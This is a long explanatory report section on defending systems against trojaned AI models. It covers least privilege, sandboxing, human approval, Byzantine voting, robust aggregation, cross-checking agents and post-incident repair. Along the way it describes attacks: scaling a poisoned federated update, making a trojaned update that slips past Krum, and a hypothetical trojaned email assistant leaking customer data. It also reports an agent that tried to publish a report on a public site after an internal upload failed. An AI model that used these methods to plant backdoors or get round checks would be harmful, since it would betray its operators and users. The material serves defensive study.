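The general method takes exponential time, but an efficient defence exists for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for the family of all logic circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and obfuscation exist.

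Decision trees are easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A tree sends each input down a branch of yes-or-no questions, and all inputs that follow the same branch get the same answer. A change that affects very few inputs therefore usually needs a very long branch. In a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one random input in a million would reach the end of a branch with 30 or more questions. The defender can reject inputs that end up on unusually long branches, but nobody has a comparable method for large language models.

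### Removing a trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a trojan without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from older work on unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* (so that they wrap around like hours on a clock) but gives the wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common result. An error planted at the original inputs does no harm, because the user almost never gives the program those inputs.

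The same approach works for a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a clean answer for an input *x*\*, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line that starts there, at distances *s* and *t*. If the suspect model's answers at those points are *y*₁ and *y*₂, extending the line back to *x*\* gives

*y*\* = (*t* · *y*₁ − *s* · *y*₂) / (*t* − *s*).

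The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. An accurate model will rarely be wrong at any one of them, even if an attacker has corrupted its answers at *x*\* and everywhere nearby. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the results. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input features.

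The basic version needs a very accurate model, because extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within *δ* when there are *n* features, nearly all the suspect model's answers must be within *δ*/(20*n*) of the truth. For a house-price model with 100 features, guaranteeing a price to within $1,000 would require nearly all the model's ordinary predictions to be within 50 cents of the true price. The true prices would also have to be that close to a linear formula. An improved version magnifies errors less but assumes that the noise in the true answers is random.

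Goldwasser and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials and for "Fourier-heavy" functions, which combine a limited number of simple patterns that each have a noticeable effect. Shallow decision trees are an example. For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender can build an entire clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures their effects on fresh, correctly labelled examples.

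All these guarantees depend on the task and hold whatever model the attacker chooses. A defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the true answers have the required structure. The main theorems also assume that every possible input is equally likely, which is far from true of photographs and sentences. Nobody has shown that recognising a face or writing a program is close to a linear function. The method is therefore promising, but it has no guarantee for most current uses of deep learning.

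Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input. Its main assumptions are that the true answers change smoothly with the input and that the trigger alters the input only slightly. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can prepare a trigger that still works despite it, or corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs.

### What an assessor can conclude

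Suppose an assessor believes there is a 1% chance that a model has a trojan of a known kind and a 0.1% chance that it has one the available tests cannot detect. The model then passes a test that catches 90% of the known kinds. The chance of a known trojan falls to about 0.1%, but the chance of an undetectable one stays at about 0.1%. Further tests can reduce the first figure but not the second.

The theorems show what an attacker could build, not how often anyone does, so the assessor has to estimate the 0.1% figure from who trained the model, who could have changed it and how much they would gain. The estimate should be higher for a rented model, because queries alone cannot detect the signature trojan, and lower for a model whose weights the assessor can examine.

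Passing a test makes known kinds of trojan less likely but does not by itself rule any out. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a model is clean even after trying to remove a trojan.

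## Restricting what each component can do

Because no test can rule out every trojan, a designer has to plan for a compromised component that has passed every check, and consider how much harm it could do with the access it has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, applies this approach to agents. The agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider, and they advise organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

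Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limits, because a model may not follow written instructions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. Nobody had tampered with these models, and an attacker could train a trojaned model to ignore such instructions whenever the trigger appears.

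### Five boundaries

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different Jing) surveys research on agents published up to June 2026 and sorts it by five boundaries. Each boundary has a contract that sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored information may cross it. Crossing a boundary is a violation only when something carries more than the contract allows. For example, a web page may give an agent facts but not orders.

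| Boundary | What should hold | Typical failure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's text remains a request | The text overrides the system's instructions, often over several turns | Relatively mature benchmarks |
| Agent and tool | Tool descriptions and results remain information | A result contains hidden instructions, or the agent picks the wrong tool | Newer benchmarks, some for the protocols that connect tools |
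| Agent and execution | Software can check a decision before it takes effect | The agent runs unsafe code or submits the wrong form | Tests of web and coding agents, but less systematic work on the checks |
| Agent and agent | A message remains a contribution | One bad message spreads or stays in shared memory | Less systematic |
| System and environment | Web pages and emails remain observations | Text on a page steers the agent | Relatively mature benchmarks |

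The best evidence concerns the two boundaries where hostile text usually enters. It is of limited help against a trojan, because the hostile behaviour is already in the model and its trigger can look like ordinary data. A filter for injected instructions may let through a trigger that is just a date or a harmless-looking phrase. The designer has a better chance of blocking the model's harmful output, such as a tool call, a command or a message to another agent.

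### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting access separately for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). Companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. If the software withholds a password, even a highly capable agent can't misuse it.

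Agents typically have access to all their tools whether or not the task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things a designer can restrict:

- which tools the agent can see;
- whether it may use a tool at the current step;
- the details of each call, such as the recipient of an email;
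- how much data the tool returns;
- how much authority the agent can pass to another agent.

The agencies give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox, which is far more access than it needs. They recommend passwords and keys that expire when the job is done. They also want software to check permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit a decision made once at start-up.

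*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call the rules do not allow. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each change would permit anything new, and if so, the change needs approval. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list tells the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. By then the rules allow a Slack message to the user but no outgoing email, so the system blocks the forwarding and the agent still posts the summary.

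On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. The attacks were injected instructions, but the same check would apply to a harmful call from a trojaned model. The model that drafts the rules is the weak point. Approval covers only later additions, so a trojaned drafter could make the first set of rules too broad. People can write that first set, or the company can have an unrelated model draft it.

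Least privilege does not stop a component from doing harm with the access its task requires. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without approval and could not reverse the change. Nothing suggests that the assistant contained a trojan, but a trojaned assistant with the same access could do the same thing.

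### Isolating code and limiting network traffic

Many agents write and run code, and a sandbox limits which files, programs and devices that code can reach. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes researchers who run generated code in containers, a common kind of sandbox, so that it cannot damage the host machine. If a Lazarus-style trojan issued a command, a sandbox would stop the attacker from gaining control of the whole computer.

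Sandboxing does not protect whatever is inside the sandbox, including any passwords the task needs. It also does not prevent harm that comes later. A model in a perfect sandbox can still write code with a security hole, and the damage occurs when somebody runs that code elsewhere.

Isolation slows a system down, though perhaps not by much. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a design that isolates each application and lets it communicate only through fixed interfaces. Its overhead was under 30% on most queries tested. Another design can return an agent to an earlier state within a few milliseconds, which makes it practical to undo a bad action inside the sandbox.

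Limits on outgoing traffic block connections to any address not on an approved list. This stops code from fetching a larger malicious program or sending files to an unlisted server, but it leaves the approved addresses open. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it, but an address list that included the site would not have. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that a trojaned model leaked secrets from a sandbox even with almost all outgoing traffic blocked. Engineers therefore need to test what can still get out.

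### Fixed formats for messages

Components often exchange free text, which can contain a false argument, an injected instruction or a customer's bank details. A fixed format makes these harder to send. Suppose one agent sorts incoming emails and may send the next agent only one of eight categories and one of four levels of urgency. There are 32 possible messages, so each carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits and would need at least 11 such messages, whereas one line of free text could hold it. The sorting agent also cannot send the next agent a persuasive paragraph.

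Fixed formats also make actions easier to check. Jing's system accepts requests with separate fields for the exact file, an operation from a short list, and the other details. The checking software then does not have to interpret a command that an attacker has written to look harmless.

The agent can still put a false value in a permitted field, for example by marking an urgent complaint as spam. And some jobs, such as replying to customers, require free text.

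### Separate memory and short-lived environments

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task and giving it only the data for that task, so a harmful record saved during one customer's conversation can't influence the next customer's. Agents that learn from past work need some records to be shared between tasks, and those remain a risk. The agencies also advise against letting agents write to the logs that investigators would use to work out what happened.

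The computing environment can be temporary too. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files and its own network limits. To protect privacy, Apple similarly designed its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too demanding for its devices, to keep no personal data after answering a request.

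Deleting the environment removes any malicious program the agent left there for a later task, but a trojan in the model remains because the next environment loads the same weights. Deletion also cannot retrieve data that has already been sent out.

### Human approval

Software can wait for a person's approval before taking actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo. The agencies' examples include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They say that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If a compromised agent made that decision, it could classify its own harmful action as routine.

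An approval must apply to exactly what the agent then does. Jing's first version checked only a description of the approved action, so an agent could replace the file after approval and run something else. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Jing fixed these faults by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid for only one use.

Approval can stop a harmful action that a reviewer recognises, but it is much less effective against a harmful change hidden in a long program, or against many small actions that each look reasonable.

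### An email assistant with a trojan

Suppose the company whose assistant answers customers' emails also lets it look up their accounts. An attacker has trojaned the assistant's base model to collect customer data and send it out when an email contains a certain phrase. The attacker opens an ordinary customer account and emails the company.

| Step | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|
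| The attacker's email arrives | The phrase activates the trojan | The phrase activates the trojan |
| The model requests every customer's record | The database returns them all | The database returns only the record of the account that the email concerns |
| The model tries to upload the data with a short program | The program runs and sends the data | The assistant has no tool for running code |
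| The model puts the data in an email | The email tool sends it to any address | The tool sends only to the address on that account |

The database restriction blocks the theft. Software rather than the model has to choose the record, because a trojaned model could request a different one. With this restriction, the attacker receives only a copy of their own details.

Restricting who can receive messages does not stop this attack, because the attacker is the rightful recipient of the reply. The restriction does matter if the trigger is a date instead of a phrase. The trojan might then activate while the assistant is helping an honest customer and try to send that customer's details to a stranger.

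If the assistant keeps notes on earlier conversations, it could copy other customers' details from them, so each email needs a separate memory. The company also trains a new adapter every month on past replies. The model may memorise personal details from those replies and repeat them without querying the database, so the company has to remove the details before training.

None of the restrictions in the table would stop a payload that gives bad advice. When the trigger appears, the assistant emails customers that the refund deadline has passed, or that they should turn off a security setting. The email gets through because the assistant uses a permitted tool, writes to the right person and reveals nothing confidential. A rule against outside links would at least stop it from sending people to a fraudulent website.

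Catching the rest requires checking the content of replies. If one reply in 1,000 is bad and staff read 100 at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. A second, unrelated model could check far more replies, if its answers are reliable.

### Lost usefulness and tired reviewers

People use agents because they can do varied work without supervision, and the main objection to these measures is that they take away much of that ability. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because engineers have to configure each new capability. It also reports that people stop reading approval requests when they get them constantly.

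Jing tested how restricting an agent affects both attacks and legitimate work, using 313 cases that included ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands and attempts to get around the rules. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could act directly, 30.8% with every control except the sandbox, and 7.7% with the full set. The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). At that rate, a team that gave an agent 200 harmless tasks a day would have to handle about 22 of them another way.

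This test suits the trojan problem because it treats the agent itself as the attacker. But one person designed both the system and the test, and the 7.7% figure relies partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, a similar share succeeded (7.6%), but individual results often differed from the simulation. Shi and colleagues report that their rules reduced attacks without making the agent less useful, so an agent may lose fewer tasks when its permissions fit each one. Losing a tenth of the tasks would be easier to justify for an agent that can make payments than for an assistant that sorts holiday photographs.

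Human review appears to be even less reliable when reviewers are tired. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more direct test, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, but that does not easily explain the decline within sessions.

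One reply is to ask people less often and about larger decisions. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Some rejections must reflect taste, but they suggest that people do read plans. Software can enforce permissions without a reviewer's attention, so a company can reserve human approval for the few actions that it can't restrict or undo.

Anthropic's own answer is an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product, and its announcement does not report how often the check blocked safe commands. A blocked agent can also try again, though Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row. If the check misses 11% of dangerous commands and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries three will get at least one through about 30% of the time.

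The checker should also run on a different base model from the agent, for the same reason that the grader in the support assistant should. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

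## Using several components so that a bad one is outvoted

A designer can put the same question to several components and accept the majority's answer, so that one bad component is outvoted. This helps when a component's job is to answer questions, because restricting its access does not stop it from giving wrong answers.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many participants are needed to reach agreement when some of them lie. They imagine generals camped around an enemy city who must either all attack or all retreat. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors who may do anything, including sending different messages to different generals. A component that may behave like one of these traitors is called Byzantine.

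The problem comes down to how one commander can reliably send an order to his lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

### Why three participants are not enough

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any method that relies on unsigned messages. The table shows two cases that look identical to Lieutenant 1.

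| Message | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | "Attack" | "Attack" |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Retreat" |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | "He told me to retreat" (a lie) | "He told me to retreat" (the truth) |

In the first case, Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal and ordered it. He cannot tell the second case from the first, so he attacks there too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his own order and retreat. So in the second case, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which breaks the first condition.

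Larger groups have the same problem unless more than two-thirds of their members are loyal. Suppose some method let 3*f* generals tolerate *f* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating *f* generals. One traitor among the three would control only *f* of the simulated generals, so the three could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating *f* traitors therefore requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

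Four participants can handle one traitor among them. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

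Unforgeable signatures remove the need for a two-thirds majority. With them, three generals can cope with one traitor among them, because a commander who sends contradictory orders has signed both. However, Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods only ensure that every working part of a system uses the same input, which may still be meaningless.

A designer often needs fewer than 3*f* + 1 components. If one trusted program sends every component the same question and counts the answers, no component can send different answers to different recipients. Three components are then enough to outvote a bad one, provided the two good ones agree. Agreement is a safe assumption for identical circuits, but language models often answer a hard question differently even when none of them is compromised. The program that counts the votes also becomes a single point of failure.

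### One bad participant in shared training

In federated learning, many participants train one model without handing over their data. For example, phones can jointly learn to predict the next word a user will type without revealing anyone's messages. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each trains it on its own data and returns the resulting change in the weights, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model:

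*G*′ = *G* + (*η*/*n*) · (sum of all (*L*ᵢ − *G*)).

Here *G* is the current model, *L*ᵢ is participant *i*'s version, *n* is the total number of participants, and *η* sets how far the model moves in each round.

A participant who trains on poisoned data and submits an ordinary update has little effect, because the server averages it with the others. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found a way around this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so an attacker who wants to replace the current model *G* with *X* can submit the change *X* − *G* multiplied by *n*/*η*, where *n* is the number of participants and *η* is the server's learning rate. Averaging then scales the change back to its intended size. In their experiments, the multiplier was 100.

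The attack was tested on an image classifier and on a word predictor trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. The image trojan made the model label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. The text trojan completed a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose, such as a brand name. Neither trojan requires anyone to tamper with the input, since an honest user might photograph a green car.

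A single attacker chosen for one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the normal task. The trojan then faded gradually as honest training continued, but even one of the weaker text trojans lasted more than 20 rounds. In longer runs, an attacker who controlled eight of the 80,000 participants averaged 50% success. Matching that with poisoned data alone took far more participants, though the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

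A server that could see each update could reject one 100 times the normal size. But individual updates can reveal private data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the total. This also hides an attacker's update. Later designs such as *ByzSecAgg* (2023) are meant to combine this privacy with resistance to bad updates.

### Averages that resist extreme values

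In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. If that participant knows the other updates, it can choose its own update to give the average any value it wants.

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose seven participants propose changes to one weight. Six are honest and propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The seventh proposes 50.

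| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Adds all seven values and divides by seven | 8.0 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest | 1.04 |
| Krum | Picks the value closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

The median works because it always equals an honest value or lies between two of them, as long as most participants are honest. The server can take the median or trimmed mean of each model weight separately.

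Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead. With *n* participants, of whom up to *f* may be Byzantine, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. In the example, with *f* = 1, each update has four nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.06 each, and the update of 50 scores about 9,575. Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two attackers could otherwise collude, one submitting an extreme value to drag the centre away and the other submitting the new centre. Its guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so seven participants can include two bad ones.

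#### An update that looks ordinary

These rules protect against updates that stand out, but a trojaned update does not have to stand out. Suppose six honest participants each move the model a distance of 1, in directions at right angles to one another, as can happen when their data differ and the model has many weights. The squared distance between any two of their updates is 1² + 1² = 2. The attacker submits a trojaned update that moves the model only 0.1, at right angles to all the others, so its squared distance from each honest update is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01.

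When each score covers four neighbours, the attacker's update scores 4 × 1.01 = 4.04 and each honest update scores 1.01 + 3 × 2 = 7.01. Krum therefore picks the attacker's update and discards the six honest ones. The attacker does not need to enlarge its update, because Krum does no averaging.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this in practice. With 1,000 participants in a round, the honest updates were so scattered that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to win. They also showed how to keep a trojaned update close to normal by training it to minimise

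*α* · (error on the normal task and the trojan) + (1 − *α*) · (how unusual the update looks),

where *α* sets the balance between the two aims.

This is consistent with the proof for Krum, which is about whether training makes progress on its main task, because a trojaned model can do that task well. The proof also assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source, whereas federated learning is largely meant to use data that differ from person to person. Similarly, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove that MultiKrum, a popular extension of Krum, is robust, but they measured robustness by how accurately a rule estimates the honest participants' average.

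Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the median stops an attacker from replacing the model with one oversized update. But it also discards useful information from unusual but honest participants. In their word-prediction test, the median reduced accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. *Edge Intelligence* (2020), a survey, describes another attack that worked against both Krum and the median, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that attacks spread over several participants withstand robust averaging better than earlier ones.

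Another option is to cap the size of each update and add random noise to the total. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Voting over data shards

When one developer holds all the training data, voting can provide a guarantee that does not depend on what the poisoned examples look like. The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example's contents, for instance by hashing them, so adding a poisoned example affects at most one shard and one vote on any input.

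Suppose there are 50 shards, and the models vote 35 to 15 for "stop sign" over "speed limit". In the worst case, each corrupted shard moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit". After nine corrupted shards, the vote is 26 to 24 and "stop sign" still wins. After ten, it is 25 to 25, and "stop sign" wins only if the rule for ties favours it. The guarantee covers nine or ten corrupted shards, depending on that rule, for any trigger and any payload. It holds even if the attacker knows how the system works, because the models trained on clean shards still vote the same way, as long as training on the same shard always produces the same model.

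The guarantee depends on how many shards are poisoned, so a thousand poisoned examples in one shard do no more harm than a single one. It applies to each input separately, and an input on which the models split 26 to 24 has almost no protection. It covers only the data, not the training code, the chip or the program that counts the votes.

Splitting the data into 50 shards makes each model less accurate, because it learns from only a fiftieth of the data, or 1,000 photographs out of 50,000. Using more shards may also add little protection. If 50 models are each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, the average vote is 35 to 15, and the right answer survives nine corrupted shards. Suppose that splitting the same data into 250 shards cuts each model's accuracy to 55%. The average vote is then about 138 to 112, and the right answer survives 12 corrupted shards.

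#### Why this is hard for language models

If the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments were spread at random over 50 shards, every shard would usually receive at least one. To guarantee that these documents could not change an answer, the answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which would require at least 501 models that all agreed. If the developer divided the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in that study into 501 shards, each would contain about 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 26 million parameters, which would be far less capable. All 501 models would also have to run for every answer.

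Free text is also hard to vote on because two models rarely write the same sentence. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the whole reply would then be only as safe as the token chosen by the narrowest margin.

Developers could more easily fine-tune a copy of one finished base model on each shard. This would protect against poison in the fine-tuning data. But a trojan already in the base model would be in every copy, so all of them could vote for the payload.

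### Agents that check each other's reasoning

Agents can examine each other's reasoning, whereas a vote counts only their answers. *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) uses this kind of examination to look for trojans. Each agent answers a question using a template that makes it write out its reasoning, and the other agent checks whether that reasoning supports the answer. Fan and Li expect a trojan to act as a shortcut from the trigger to the payload, so that the agent's answer does not follow from its reasoning.

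In the tests, the trigger was the string "cf", and the payload was to choose option C in a multiple-choice question. Without the defence, the trigger worked on 92% to 99% of questions. In one example, both agents reasoned correctly that gravity keeps the planets in orbit but then chose C, "electrical". Each agent detected that the other's answer contradicted its reasoning.

PeerGuard flagged 77% to 97% of triggered answers, depending on the question set and on whether the agents ran on GPT-4o or Llama 3. With an instruction to think step by step in place of the template, it flagged 39% to 77%. PeerGuard wrongly flagged at most about 8% of answers to questions without the trigger. It worked about as well when both agents were compromised as when only one was.

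That last result probably depends on how narrow the trojan was. The trojan changed which option an agent chose but not its ability or willingness to criticise the other agent. A compromised agent wrongly flagged an honest one in only 0.5% to 7% of cases. If the attacker had also made it accuse honest agents, the user would have had two agents accusing each other and no third agent to settle the matter. Fan and Li believe the method extends to larger groups but tested only pairs.

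The PeerGuard experiments also used only one trigger, and they planted the trojan with hidden instructions in the prompt, not by changing the weights. A trojan trained into the weights could produce false reasoning that fits its false answer. The trained insider in Ju and colleagues' debates did this, and filtering the messages recovered only part of the accuracy lost to it. PeerGuard is therefore useful evidence that its defence works against crude trojans that leave the reasoning intact.

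### When several votes count as one

Every method in this section assumes that most of the components will not fail together. Suppose each of three components has a 1% chance of carrying a trojan. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two are compromised is about 0.03%. If all three run on the same base model and any trojan would come from that model, the probability is 1%, the same as for a single component.

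Choosing models from different companies avoids the most obvious overlap, but their ordinary mistakes are still similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

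Two studies in 2026 calculated what this does to a panel of judges. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. However many judges join, this number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. The table includes results from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

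| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

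In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one question. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on that test and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

The three leading models in the third row come from three companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time. They shared an error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open-weight models made the panel more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. A designer may have to give up some everyday accuracy for a panel that is harder to corrupt.

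*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

All these studies measured unintended errors, not how likely two models are to share a trojan. They are still relevant because an attacker needs to control fewer votes when uncompromised judges are already wrong together. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, two judges running on the same model had less similar errors than judges running on different models, yet a trojan in the shared model could control both. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

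A designer should therefore give each base model a single vote, however many agents run on it. Even then, models with different names may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages or on outputs from the same teacher model.

Comparing models' wrong answers can reveal some hidden connections between them. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An operator who sees agreement like that should count the two models as one vote until the suppliers explain it.

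## Replacing, repairing or filtering a suspect model

A scan, a strange pattern of votes or an incident can make an operator suspect a model without proving that it has a trojan. The safest first step is to take the model out of service, or at least cut off its access to tools and data, and keep a copy of it and its logs to examine later. The operator can then return to an earlier version, switch to a different model, or try to make the suspect one safe to use.

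Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version is clean. If the suspect component is a recent adapter or an edit to the weights, the last signed checkpoint before that change is a good choice. If it is the base model, every version built on it may have the same trojan.

Replacing a general-purpose open-weight model is often cheap, so the operator may not need to find out whether the suspicion was right. A model that a company trained on scarce data is harder to replace. Reese and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs cost little to collect but medical images can cost a great deal. Customers who rent a model have no weights to repair, so they can only switch models or filter the model's inputs and outputs.

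### Tracing what the model touched

Removing a model does not undo what it has already done. The operator has to trace everything that came directly or indirectly from the model while it was in use.

Suppose a company installs a fine-tuned coding model on 1 May, and on 1 August a scanner recovers what looks like a trigger.

| What the model left behind | Why it still matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
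| An adapter trained on top of it in June | It may have learned from the model's outputs | Withdraw it and train a new one for the replacement model |
| A small model trained on its answers in July | It may have inherited the trojan | Suspend it and retrain it without those answers |
| 400 notes in the agents' shared memory | Other agents may act on a false or hostile note | Restore the April backup, or check each note |
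| 90 changes to the company's software | A security hole works without the model | Review them all, starting with logins and payments |
| Passwords it could read | It may have sent them out | Replace them |

The small model is the easiest to overlook because it runs without the suspect one. If it wrote 30 notes in July, a search for the suspect model's notes would miss them. Restoring the April backup would remove all these notes, but also three months of useful ones.

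The cut-off date is only as reliable as the evidence for it. If the company had used an earlier version from the same supplier since January, that version might have had the trojan too, and the search would have to start in January. The company also needs logs of which model produced which output. Without them, it has to treat every software change since the cut-off as suspect.

### Four ways to repair a model

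The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, in the hope that this will overwrite the trojan. This can fail, as with Ji and colleagues' altered feature extractors, because clean data do not contain the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight trojans in language models and then, as a control, briefly trained the models on clean text. The trojans stayed active. Wen and colleagues' length trojan also partly survived substantial retraining.

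In fine-pruning, engineers run clean inputs through the network, remove the neurons that hardly respond, and then fine-tune the rest to recover any lost accuracy. The method relies on the trojan using neurons that the model does not need for ordinary inputs. An attacker can defeat it by training the trojan into neurons that the model does need, so that removing them also damages its ordinary performance.

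Unlearning requires a candidate trigger, which trigger inversion or a scanner may supply. Engineers add the candidate to ordinary examples, pair them with the correct answers and fine-tune the model on them. The payload then counts as an error, so training penalizes it. This works if the candidate is close enough to the real trigger and the model has no second trojan with a different trigger.

Distillation used as a repair trains the student only on clean inputs. Reese and colleagues describe a version that also trains the student to match the teacher's attention and needs only 5% of the clean training data. Both rely on the teacher's behaviour on clean inputs carrying no trace of the trojan. Subliminal learning gives reason to doubt this when teacher and student share a base model.

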